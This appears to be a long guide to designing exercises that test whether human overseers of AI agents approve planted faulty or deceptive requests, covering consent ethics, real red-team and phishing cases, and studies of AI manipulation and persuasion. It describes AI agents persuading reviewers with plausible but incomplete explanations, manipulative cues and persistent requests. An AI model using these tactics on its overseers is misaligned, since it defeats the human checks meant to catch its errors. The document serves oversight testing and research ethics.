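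- **Premise alignment** is how well the message's story fits the recipient's work. A message scores higher if it resembles a normal workplace process, is relevant to the person's job, matches other current events, or makes the person worry about what will happen if they do nothing. It scores lower if staff have recently had training or warnings about that kind of message.

The raters then combine the cues and the fit into an overall difficulty rating. A message is harder to detect when it has fewer cues and fits the recipient's work more closely, so the same email can be hard for the accounts department and easy for engineers. A 5% failure rate would be reassuring if the message was very difficult, but a bad sign if it was very easy.

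Evaluators can use both parts of the scale for requests from an AI agent, but they would need a new list of cues. Spelling errors are not a useful cue if the agent writes well. Better cues would be a mismatch between the agent's description of a change and the change itself, a permission that the task doesn't need, or a missing test result. Premise alignment would almost always be high, because asking for approval is a normal part of the agent's job. Most planted items may therefore be rated as harder to detect, and evaluators should be careful about comparing their failure rates with those from ordinary phishing tests.

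The messages also have to be rated after the exercise. In a phishing test, a person can rate one fixed email before sending it to everyone, but an AI attacker may write a different message to each reviewer and change its approach after a refusal. Two raters could score those messages from the logs without knowing which requests succeeded. Raters who know may well decide that the successful requests were the difficult ones.

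### Evidence from people and technology

A single success rate can combine different kinds of failure. *Stealing for science* (2012) describes a study in which Dimkov had students try to steal laptops, and 30 of their 60 attempts succeeded. Some worked because someone had left a door unlocked, and others because a staff member believed a false story. The 50% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often people who received a deceptive request gave in to it.

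The planners should also define success before the exercise begins. Kirk and colleagues tested one employee who was friendly and helpful to the caller but refused to redirect a payment. They counted winning her trust as a significant degree of penetration, but from a defender's point of view, she protected the money. Her trust and her refusal are both worth recording, but separately.

For each item, the log should contain at least the request, the results of the automated checks, what the overseer's screen showed during the review, the decision and its time, and any escalation. Without a record of the screen, nobody can tell whether the overseer ignored a warning or never saw one. The evaluators also need to know which versions of the model, its instructions and the monitor were used, since changing any of these partway through changes the test.

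Two assessments by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) show why the log has to cover people and technology together. CISA attacked the networks of critical-infrastructure organisations at their request, using both phishing and technical methods.

*CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Network Monitoring and Hardening*, published in February 2023, describes a test of a large organisation with several sites and what CISA considered a mature security posture. The red team got in by phishing, then moved through the network without the defenders noticing. The defenders didn't respond even when the team deliberately made itself easier to detect. However, multi-factor authentication prompts kept the team out of one sensitive business system. CISA recommended establishing a baseline of normal network activity, testing staff procedures regularly, and using login methods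 that resist phishing.

In the second, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), phishing fooled an employee, but a technical control blocked the team's software. The team later got in through an access point that another company left behind after a security test. CISA found that the organisation relied too heavily on tools that monitor individual computers and had too little protection at the network level. It also found that leaders had given low priority to a weakness their security staff had reported, and it recommended continuous training and resources for staff.

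In the second case, a test of people alone would have recorded the phishing as a failure, and a test of the blocking control alone would have recorded a success. The combined record shows that the employee made a mistake and the control compensated for it. In the first case, the technology kept the team out of one system, but the people watching the network missed everything else. Single campaigns like these can't establish a failure rate, but they give evaluators a good reason to log every safeguard an item reaches, including those after the first failure.

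### Debriefing and cleaning up

At the end of a threat-led test, the testers and the blue team replay the attack together. The European Commission wants both sides to have each other's reports before the replay, and calls for a joint exercise afterwards where they can explore other scenarios. These steps help the defenders find moments when they had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

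In an AI exercise, the evaluators should ask the overseers what they saw and why they made their decisions before revealing which items were planted. Once a reviewer knows that a change contained a fault, she may remember feeling uneasy about it even if she didn't at the time. The evaluators should base the replay on the log of the agent's actions.

Debriefings can go badly for the people who were deceived. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests*, by a security practitioner, argues for leaving staff out of such tests. The author has seen employees who clicked on test emails receive formal reprimands, lose privileges and, in one case, get scolded in front of the whole company. These harms are a strong argument against adding a phishing email to a routine penetration test, since the client could have guessed that somebody would click. They are a weaker argument against testing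 people who oversee AI, because evaluators can't assess their judgement any other way. But managers can repair the process without knowing who approved which planted item, and NIST's technical guide likewise advises against using the results to single people out.

The testers also have to undo what they did. The European Commission requires them to remove backdoors and malware, and to securely delete any passwords or keys they obtained. The leftover access point that CISA's team used shows why this is necessary. After an AI exercise, the clean-up should also cover the agent's saved notes and memory, any exceptions that reviewers granted during the test, and planted changes that other people may have copied into their own work.

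### Where staff testing stops being a guide

Most staff tests simulate a stranger or someone pretending to be a colleague. Kelm and Volkamer focus on external threats even in the internal part of their framework. Much of the usual advice to staff is therefore about checking identity, for example by calling back on a known number, looking at the sender's address or asking for a badge. None of this helps an overseer when a request really comes from the company's own AI agent, because she already knows where it came from and has to judge whether the proposed action is safe.

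Staff tests also measure how people respond at a single moment, while an overseer may deal with the same agent hundreds of times a week. If the agent has been right on the last 2,000 changes, the overseer has a sensible reason to read the next one less carefully. A single deceptive email can't reproduce that history. Even a threat-led test, with at least 12 weeks of active testing, mostly measures how an organisation responds to an intruder. An exercise with overseers has to include enough ordinary, acceptable work for their normal habits to show, or use reviewers who have already formed those habits on the job.

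The schedule doesn't transfer well either. TIBER-EU tests normally take place about every three years because they are expensive and demanding. An AI system's operators may replace its model several times in that period, and each new model may write better explanations or make different mistakes. Reviewers who passed the last exercise fairly could be unprepared for the new model, so there should be at least a smaller exercise before it receives the old one's permissions.

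## Consent, deception and protection of the people tested

An overseer who knows that the next ten changes include a planted fault will probably read them more carefully than usual. If nobody tells her about the test, she is more likely to work as she normally does, but she hasn't agreed to take part. Evaluators can greatly reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by asking overseers to agree to be tested without telling them when the test will happen or which items belong to it.

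It is easy to overstate how much a warning reduces a test's realism. Mouton, Malan and colleagues (2015), in *Necessity for Ethics in Social Engineering Research*, give changed behaviour as the reason some studies go without informed consent, but they do not measure it. The effect probably depends on how much people know and how recently they were told. For example, telling people that a test will happen this afternoon is very different from having them sign an agreement two months beforehand.

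### Four consent designs

| Design | What participants know | Effect on the results | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full advance notice | The date, the purpose and the kind of attack | Extra alertness probably lowers the miss rate, so the result is close to a best case | Nobody deceives them, though they may feel watched |
| General consent to unannounced tests | That tests will happen within a stated period, but not when or with which items | Behaviour is probably close to normal after the first few days | They can refuse beforehand, but a miss may still embarrass them |
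| Consent with the purpose withheld | That they are in a study, but not what it measures | They don't look for the planted items, but they know that someone is observing them | They have agreed to be deceived only if the consent form says so |
| No consent | Nothing | They get no warning, although poor design can still ruin the results | They have no choice, and may never find out |

Evaluators can find some weaknesses without deceiving anyone by telling reviewers fully about the test beforehand. Reviewers who miss a fault even when they are looking for one will probably also miss it when they are busy with ordinary work. Catching the fault is much weaker evidence that they would catch it without notice.

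General consent is the best default for staff who oversee an AI system. The longer the period it covers, the less advance notice of testing should affect any one decision. Ten planted changes are 25% of a reviewer's work when spread among 40 changes in one afternoon, but only 0.5% among 2,000 changes over three months. Few people can stay on high alert for that long.

Staff can be told about a test without being asked to consent to it. In *Refining the POINTER "Human Firewall" Pentesting Framework*, the employer announces a week ahead that an ethical hacker will test the company's cyber security, but doesn't mention that the hacker will be testing the staff. The framework's own ethical principles include letting people opt out, but staff can't sensibly decide whether to do so if they don't know they are being tested.

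Staff may also feel unable to refuse when their employer asks. Someone outside their management should collect the answers and keep them confidential, and the evaluators should send planted items only to people who agreed. But if 12 of 20 reviewers agree, the results describe only those 12, who may be more confident than the other eight. The evaluators should therefore report how many declined.

Withholding the study's purpose works best with stand-ins, the participants recruited to take the place of real overseers. Their consent form can say that the study will hide or misrepresent something until the end, so they agree to some deception in advance without knowing what form it will take.

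### The flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches (small proposed code changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They used false identities and didn't ask for permission. The researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that maintainers who knew about the study would have been looking for the patches.

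The accounts differ on how many patches the researchers sent. IEEE S&P (2021), a statement by the security conference that had accepted the resulting paper, lists five: three flawed, one valid, and one sent by accident. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four, apparently leaving out the accidental one. Both report that none of the flawed patches got into the kernel.

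The conference's reviewers rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly raised an ethical concern, which the others didn't take up. Objections came in November 2020, after the abstract appeared on Twitter. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists wrote to the conference chairs, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that they saw no sign that an ethics board had approved an experiment on developers. They also pointed out that the maintainers were already overburdened, and warned that the study could damage trust between academics and open-source projects.

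The chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that the study wasn't research on human subjects, so the conference kept the paper. IEEE S&P later called this a mistake, because researchers should get such a decision before they run an experiment. It also found that the researchers had given the board too little detail.

In April 2021, the same group sent patches for a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, thought they continued the experiment. He asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university and to review all its earlier ones, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (2021). The researchers counted 190 unrelated patches under review. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers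 helped. The April patches were poor work sent in good faith. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, asked whether the community owed the university an apology for saying otherwise.

The researchers apologised on 24 April and withdrew the paper two days later. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) write that they should have asked community leaders to approve the study's goals and methods beforehand. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* go further and require full disclosure to each developer involved and their explicit agreement. The conference announced an ethics committee that could reject papers regardless of their technical merit.

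The secrecy produced very little evidence. The maintainers rejected all three flawed patches, but IEEE S&P notes that the flaws were not necessarily the reason. Three patches are also too few to estimate a failure rate. The conference's committee concluded that the experiments didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have had equal or better scientific value, with much less potential for harm.

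### What research ethics requires

Research ethics allows deception if researchers have a good reason for it and do something to repair its effects afterwards. IEEE S&P judged the Linux study against the Menlo Report (2012), which adapts older principles for research on people to computing. The report asks researchers to respect people's autonomy, balance probable harm against likely benefit, distribute the burdens of research fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. Researchers must also consider the autonomy of people who aren't subjects of a study but may be affected by it.

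The US Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, sets conditions for waiving or altering consent. The research must carry no more than minimal risk, it must be impracticable without the change, and the change must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also tell participants afterwards what they left out. Inconvenience alone doesn't make research impracticable. If a team's reviewers would agree to unannounced tests, its evaluators can't claim that testing them without consent was necessary.

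In a debriefing, the evaluators should tell participants what was false, why they used deception, and what they will do with the data. Mouton and colleagues recommend debriefing people one to one and reassuring them that falling for such attacks is common. In an AI exercise, the evaluators should also explain which of the agent's requests were part of the test, so that the reviewer knows which of her earlier decisions concerned real work.

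Debriefing people early may warn colleagues who have yet to be tested, but delaying it leaves people with false beliefs for longer. Short rounds of testing can keep the wait to a few days, and anyone who is upset should hear the truth at once. The Linux researchers say that they reported their findings to the community before submitting the paper, but telling a community about a study does not replace debriefing the individuals who were in it.

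The American Psychological Association's ethics code also allows deceived participants to withdraw their data. This can distort the results, because people who did badly have more reason to withdraw. Suppose 20 reviewers each see ten planted items. Sixteen miss one item each and the other four miss five each, which makes 36 misses in 200, or 18%. If those four withdraw their data, the miss rate falls to 16 in 160, or 10%.

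The evaluators shouldn't try to avoid this by discouraging withdrawal. They can publish the 10% along with the number of people who withdrew, and add a worst-case figure that assumes those four missed everything (56 in 200, or 28%). They should also set a deadline for withdrawal, because they can't find a person's data once they have removed everything that links it to her.

A reader commenting at LWN pointed out that many companies send their staff fake phishing emails without asking anyone. Another replied that someone senior has authorised those tests and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow monitoring. The employer's authority matters, but employees who accept monitoring haven't thereby agreed to be lied to.

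An exercise that a company runs only to fix its own approval process is usually an internal test. If the evaluators also want to draw general conclusions about overseers, they are doing research and should get an ethics review first. Evaluators who might publish later should follow the research standard from the start, because they can't get consent afterward. IEEE S&P warns that ethics boards may be unfamiliar with security problems, so at least one ethics reviewer should understand what an approved change can do.

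### GoDaddy's holiday bonus

On 14 December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent hundreds of employees an email that promised a $650 bonus because it couldn't hold its annual holiday party, and asked them to fill in some details by that Friday. Two days later, its security chief told about 500 of them that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake a training course, according to The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020). GoDaddy reported record customer growth that year, but had also laid off or reassigned hundreds of staff during the pandemic.

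Employees sent screenshots to the newspaper, and the test caused an uproar on social media. GoDaddy apologised for the insensitivity but defended the test as a copy of real attacks, Gadgets 360 reports. Tribune Publishing, a newspaper group, had made much the same mistake that September, when its test promised $5,000 to $10,000, and it also apologised.

The test was also a poor measurement. The number of people who failed means little without the number who received the email. Since the email appeared to come from GoDaddy's own domain, checking the sender's address wouldn't have helped employees much. They may have learned mainly that their company was willing to lie to them about money, which is a problem if the security team later needs them to trust a real message.

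### Whether realism requires harsh pretexts

Real attackers promise money, make threats, and use what they know about their targets. If an exercise leaves all of this out, managers may conclude that their staff can resist attacks that nobody has tried on them. This is the serious argument behind GoDaddy's defence.

However, evaluators of AI oversight mostly need to know whether a reviewer approves something she should refuse, and they can make that decision difficult without hurting her or using threats, private information or false promises. They can make the fault subtle, give her a long queue, and have the agent offer a plausible but incomplete explanation and ask again after a refusal.

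A mild test won't reveal whether an overseer who refuses a persistent agent would still give in to a threat of dismissal. Evaluators can get part of the answer from an open drill, in which they tell the overseer that a threatening message is fake and see whether she can reach a second approver. The drill doesn't show whether she would do so when frightened, so the evaluators should record resistance to threats as untested.

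Harm is also hard to predict. Mouton and colleagues discuss a nurse who died by suicide after radio presenters fooled her in a prank on a hospital. The presenters hadn't meant to hurt her. Evaluators can't know which participants are already under strain, so they should leave a wide margin of safety.

Mouton and colleagues examined ten ethical questions about social engineering using three traditions in moral philosophy. They applied virtue ethics by considering what a person of good character would do, based on two professional codes of conduct. They applied utilitarianism by weighing the consequences for everyone affected, and deontology by considering whether an act follows moral rules, such as the rule against lying. Five of their questions are the most relevant here.

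| Question | Virtue ethics | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| May researchers mislead people about what they are consenting to? | No | Yes | No |
| May testers exploit a weakness that most people share? | No | Yes | No |
| May researchers test people's susceptibility if they debrief them properly? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should an employee who wasn't negligent suffer for a successful attack? | No | No | No |
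| May testers name the employees who fell for an attack? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The utilitarian approvals depend on the research being useful, which Mouton and colleagues largely assume. The Linux study created a lot of work for other people and provided weak support for its claims. A utilitarian also has to compare deception with the alternatives, and a simulated project would have been the better choice by that standard.

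The paper judges the deontological objections by the rule that one should do to others only what they have consented to. Someone who has knowingly agreed to unannounced tests with false messages has consented to much of what those tests involve. General consent therefore partly answers these objections, though not for people who think lying is always wrong.

The case for naming employees is less convincing because it relies on managers responding with training, or on a duty to report everything management asks for. Mouton and colleagues themselves warn that managers may want to get rid of an employee who failed. *Refining the POINTER “Human Firewall” Pentesting Framework* takes the opposite position and identifies nobody. This is the better rule, because testers can honestly report an accurate count of failures without naming anyone.

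### Limits in employment, data-protection and AI law

Data-protection law applies as soon as a log connects a decision to a person. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this includes a log that replaces names with code numbers if someone still has the key. The employer needs a legal basis for keeping such data, and consent is often a weak one at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. Many employers rely instead on their legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against the interests of staff. Evaluators may therefore need participants' consent to the exercise for ethical reasons and a separate legal basis for the data.

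The GDPR also requires employers to tell staff what data they collect and why. They can usually do this without revealing test dates or planted items. If the stated purpose is to test safeguards, employers would find it hard to justify using the results in a performance review. *Refining the POINTER “Human Firewall” Pentesting Framework* treats gathering information from employees' social media as illegal under the GDPR. That is probably too sweeping, but evaluators would struggle to explain why a test of code review needed that information.

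Employment law varies from country to country. In Germany, works councils have a say in the use of technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would probably include a detailed log of reviewers' decisions. In English law, an employer who deceives staff without good reason risks breaching its duty to maintain trust and confidence. A signed consent form doesn't remove these duties, so a local employment lawyer should read the evaluation plan.

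Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

An agent that deceives a reviewer could well meet every condition of the ban except the last, which concerns significant harm. Such harm is unlikely if her approval only changes a test copy and she soon learns the truth. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a careful exercise, but an exercise in which the agent made her believe she was about to lose her job would be harder to defend.

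The EU AI Act exempts research and testing on AI systems before they go on the market or into service, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so evaluators shouldn't count on it. Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so evaluators who want to know how stressed the reviewers were should ask them.

### A checklist for the ethics reviewer

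The ethics reviewer should be independent of the team that wants to deploy the AI system, and should see the plan before anyone recruits participants. The plan should answer these questions:

1. Could full notice, stand-ins or a simulated project answer the same question? If so, the evaluators should use that method.
2. What exactly have participants agreed to, and for how long? The form should mention false messages, and managers shouldn't learn who declined.
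3. Do any messages contain threats, private information or promises that the company won't keep? The evaluators should remove them.
4. Does the attacker pose as a real colleague? That colleague has to agree first, because suspicion may stick to them afterwards.
5. Can the exercise reach customers, outside developers or anyone else who hasn't agreed? The evaluators should block those channels, so that no outsider ends up in the position of the people whom AISI's agents approached in July 2026. They also need a plan for warning and helping outsiders if the block fails.
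6. Who will help a participant in distress? Besides a stop rule, participants need someone to talk to who doesn't report to their manager.
7. Who will debrief each participant, and how soon?
8. How long do participants have to withdraw their data, and how will the results account for withdrawals?
9. Who can connect results to names, and when will they delete the link?
10. Have the evaluators checked the legal basis for the data and consulted staff representatives where the law requires it?
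11. Has management agreed in writing not to use individual results for discipline, pay, promotion or dismissal? This should also rule out compulsory retraining for those who failed. If the company wants an exception for real misconduct that comes to light during the exercise, the consent form has to say so.

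## Choosing who plays the overseer and who plays the attacker

An ethics reviewer will ask whether stand-ins could play the overseer instead of real staff. Stand-ins can be recruited participants or simulated people, which are characters played by a language model. Using either avoids deceiving staff, but evaluators then need evidence that the stand-ins' decisions predict those of real overseers. Evaluators also have to choose the attacker carefully, because almost any overseer will look reliable against a weak one.

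### Four kinds of overseer

| Overseer | Realism | Risk | Cost | Repeatability | Whom the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real staff at their own work | Highest, with their real queue, habits and history with the agent | Highest, because mistakes can reach live systems and deception can damage trust | High, since directors must watch throughout | Low, because a small team soon learns what to expect | That team, with that system, at that time |
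| Recruited professionals in a copy of the workplace | High for skill, lower for habits and consequences | Moderate, since they can agree to deception beforehand and their approvals change nothing real | High, for fees and for building the copy | Fair, because new recruits can review the same items | People with similar skills who follow a similar process |
| Online participants | Low for specialist decisions, fair for simple ones | Fairly low, though deception can still upset people | Low per person | Good, with large new samples | People's general reactions to a message or a screen |
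| Simulated people | Unknown until someone compares them with real people | None to the overseer, though the attacker still needs containment | Very low | Highest, though two runs can still differ | That model, with those instructions |

A professional programmer playing the overseer in a copy of the workplace can judge whether a folder should be open to the whole company. But unlike a real overseer, she hasn't watched the agent get 2,000 changes right, and nothing happens to her if she approves a bad one. Evaluators can recreate some of that history by having her review a week of ordinary changes before the first planted bad one, but the consequences are much harder to recreate.

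Most online participants couldn't judge the folder permissions. They can still help answer simpler questions, such as whether people read a warning next to the approve button. Earlier tests of this kind have also included human participants, such as Anthropic's 2024 sabotage evaluations.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 online participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers did the work at Google DeepMind and tested one of its own models, Gemini 3 Pro.

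Each participant first gave an opinion on a public policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** Participants chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues to reach it.
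- **Non-explicit steering:** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions ruled out deception and invented facts.
- **Control:** Participants had no chat and read cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser, and they could give up or risk part of their bonus payment. The organisations and products didn't exist, and participants were debriefed at the end.

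The table compares each group that talked to the model with the group that read the cards. The figures are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference. A dagger marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04† |
| Belief grew stronger | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
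| Belief changed sides | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Belief changed sides | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79† |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20† | 1.07† |
| Commitment in principle | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16† | 1.05† |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.16† |
| Commitment of money | Non-explicit | 1.25† | 1.38 | 1.02† |

Odds ratios can make an effect look larger than it is. In finance, 65% of the participants who began by preferring the other fund switched to the model's choice after explicit steering, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The switching rate was a little under twice as high, but the odds ratio is 3.44.

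The model generally had less effect on what people did than on what they believed. In public policy, it got more people to sign a petition, but the evidence that it increased donations is weak. Approving a change is an action, so evaluators who only ask reviewers whether they believed the agent may misjudge the danger.

The weak results in health may partly reflect the comparison group, because the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus group reviews, changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the model repetitive and less helpful on health, possibly because of its safety guardrails. In an exercise with overseers, a sensible comparison is the same agent making an ordinary, honest request, because that is what reviewers usually see.

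Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. If a company's reviewers work in two countries, results from testing reviewers in one may not apply to those in the other.

### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to manipulate (how often it uses manipulative cues) from its *efficacy* (how far people change their beliefs or actions). They counted eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform.

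In the public-policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But the model changed the minds of about 49% of its opponents under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and the difference wasn't significant. The cards changed the minds of 31%. Explicit steering therefore produced more than three times as many manipulative responses but changed few or no extra minds. It did work better on some measures in finance and health.

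Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on outside sources of information. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Another language model counted these cues, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones.

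In an exercise with overseers, a count of manipulative phrases can't replace a count of wrong approvals, because an agent may get a bad change approved with a calm, plausible explanation that contains no cue from the list. Failed manipulation is also worth recording, since an agent that threatens a reviewer has behaved badly even if she rejects the change.

### Overseeing an agent on deceptive websites

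People in the DeepMind studies talked to the model but didn't supervise its work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied supervision more directly in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social-media and video sites. Each task included one "dark pattern", a design that misleads or pressures the user, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data or a false claim that registration is compulsory.

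Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about dark patterns. In the oversight tasks, participants watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

Tang and colleagues report that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. That count includes four ties in which everyone avoided it in both conditions, so the rate rose in ten tasks and fell in two. The simple average across tasks rose from 72% to 85%. The largest gain was on the pre-ticked box, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% with the agent. The rate fell from 40% to 25% on forced registration. Each condition had only about 11 people per task, so one person's decision moves a rate by roughly nine points.

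It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the overseers. In an earlier phase, Operator worked alone and avoided 11 of the patterns, but stopped to ask the user about the other five. Under human oversight, people did worst on those five, where the decision was theirs, with rates from 25% to 82%. The rates for the other 11 were all above 90%. Operator was also the most cautious of the six agents in the study, whereas a control evaluation assumes an agent that works against its overseer.

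The participants often protected themselves by stopping a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Every site contained a manipulation, so stopping always counted as a success. In a job where most requests are harmless, the same habit would produce many false alarms.

Participants overseeing the agent also looked mainly at what it had chosen and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice. Several wanted more control over decisions about money and preferences. An exercise with stand-ins should use the same screen as the real job, because the screen can change what an overseer notices.

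### How well simulated people match real ones

Studies from 2026 suggest that simulated people resemble real ones in broad patterns but differ in details that evaluators need. These studies all concern opinions, so none shows whether a simulated reviewer would approve the same code change as a real one.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person, using their demographic details, personality traits and starting opinion. Five of the six models showed no significant overall lean.

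The match was worse for individuals. The six models' average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. All of them produced too many neutral opinions, changed opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and failed to identify which comments people would find convincing. Without the real starting opinions, the simulations failed altogether, and the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. An instruction to "act like a tired senior engineer" may therefore add less realism than it seems to. Rare, large changes of mind also matter most in oversight, where one wrong approval can be enough for an attack to succeed.

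*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) draws on online discussions in which people confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. It reports that models and people agreed on the strongest signs of a persuasive reply but differed on finer ones. People responded more to new content, assertive language and emotion, while models gave more weight to formatting and signs of credibility. Every model also became harder to persuade when it observed the discussion from outside instead of playing the person receiving the reply. A small change in the instructions could therefore make a simulated overseer look more vigilant.

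Simulated people can also be far too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested them with a crude persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. It shifted the beliefs of ordinary simulated people more than real arguments from GPT-5 did. It moved one simulated person from about 3 to 92 on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5 hardly moved the same person.

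The crude persuader ranked first or second out of six with ordinary simulated people, but last with a more structured simulator that tracks related beliefs and updates them after each message. That simulator's conversations scored about as human-like as real ones, though the judge was another language model. The simulator was only slightly better at predicting what particular people would believe. Moore and colleagues treat that comparison as a pilot. Evaluators who choose their attacker by its success against simulated people could easily pick the wrong one.

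A simulated target can also change the attacker's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative cues more than doubled, from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. The researchers think the likely cause was how the simulated participants conversed. They could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the result, so the rates may not be strictly comparable.

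### Whether human testers understate the threat

Professional testers understand the limits of their authority and can stop when someone is upset. But they may be less persuasive than the AI system they are imitating.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

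AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 more than elite debaters. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 7 pence.

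Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accuracy made little difference to persuasion, and people were poor at noticing false claims.

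Human testers therefore probably understate the threat when an agent can send a reviewer long explanations and answer every objection immediately. If the approval screen allows only a few lines, with a delay between messages, skilled testers may be a fair substitute for the agent. Evaluators can test this by running the same attack with and without limits on message length and speed.

These numbers may not apply directly to oversight. The participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas a busy reviewer may skip a 300-word message. They also discussed politics with a stranger, while an overseer evaluates work from a familiar system and can check some of its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, but a real tester could prepare long messages in advance. People may also be more persuasive by telephone or in person, which the experiments didn't cover. AI's effect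 on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, but this matters little for oversight because the overseer only has to be persuaded long enough to approve something.

### Making the attacker strong enough

For most exercises, the main attacker should be a contained AI model, with human testers planning the attacks and supervising it. The testers can also run attacks themselves through channels where they have an advantage, such as telephone calls. This makes good use of the testers' time, which can be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, paid canvassers £140 an hour. Using a model also allows many runs with the same instructions, though its wording will vary between runs.

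Containment has to account for the possibility that a model will mistake real participants for simulated ones, as happened in July 2026. A fast automatic filter for threats and private information, together with live supervision, interferes less with the attack than having a director read each message before it reaches the reviewer. Reading every message would slow the attacker to roughly human speed and remove much of the advantage that the evaluators want to measure. The evaluators should record every message the filter blocks, since each block weakens the attack.

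The attacking model should be at least as capable as the one in deployment. Safety training may still make it refuse or attack weakly, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the attack with an ordinary request for approval of the same faulty change. If both get the same number of wrong approvals, either the attack is no more persuasive than an ordinary request or the reviewers are already failing without it. Evaluators should also try more than one set of instructions, because telling the model to manipulate reviewers doesn't reliably produce the strongest attack.

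### From simulated people to real staff

Before recruiting any participants, evaluators should use simulated people to check that the channel restrictions, the stop switch and the log all work, and that the attacker's messages stay within the agreed limits. They should also try the crude approach that fooled the simulated people in the study by Moore and colleagues. A simulated reviewer who approves a faulty change because the agent repeats "this change is safe" isn't a useful opponent, and results from even a better one can't be used to estimate how often real people would fail.

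Consenting professionals come next, in a copy of the workplace with the real screens and a realistic mix of work. Online participants can help beforehand with plain questions about wording or layout. Before the evaluators move on to real staff, the professionals' results should establish three things:

1. Some of them can find the planted faults when they know to look. If none can, the items are unfair, or the reviewers lack information they would need in the real job too.
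2. The attack is tolerable. Participants should be able to say in the debriefing whether it upset them, and the evaluators should change it if it did.
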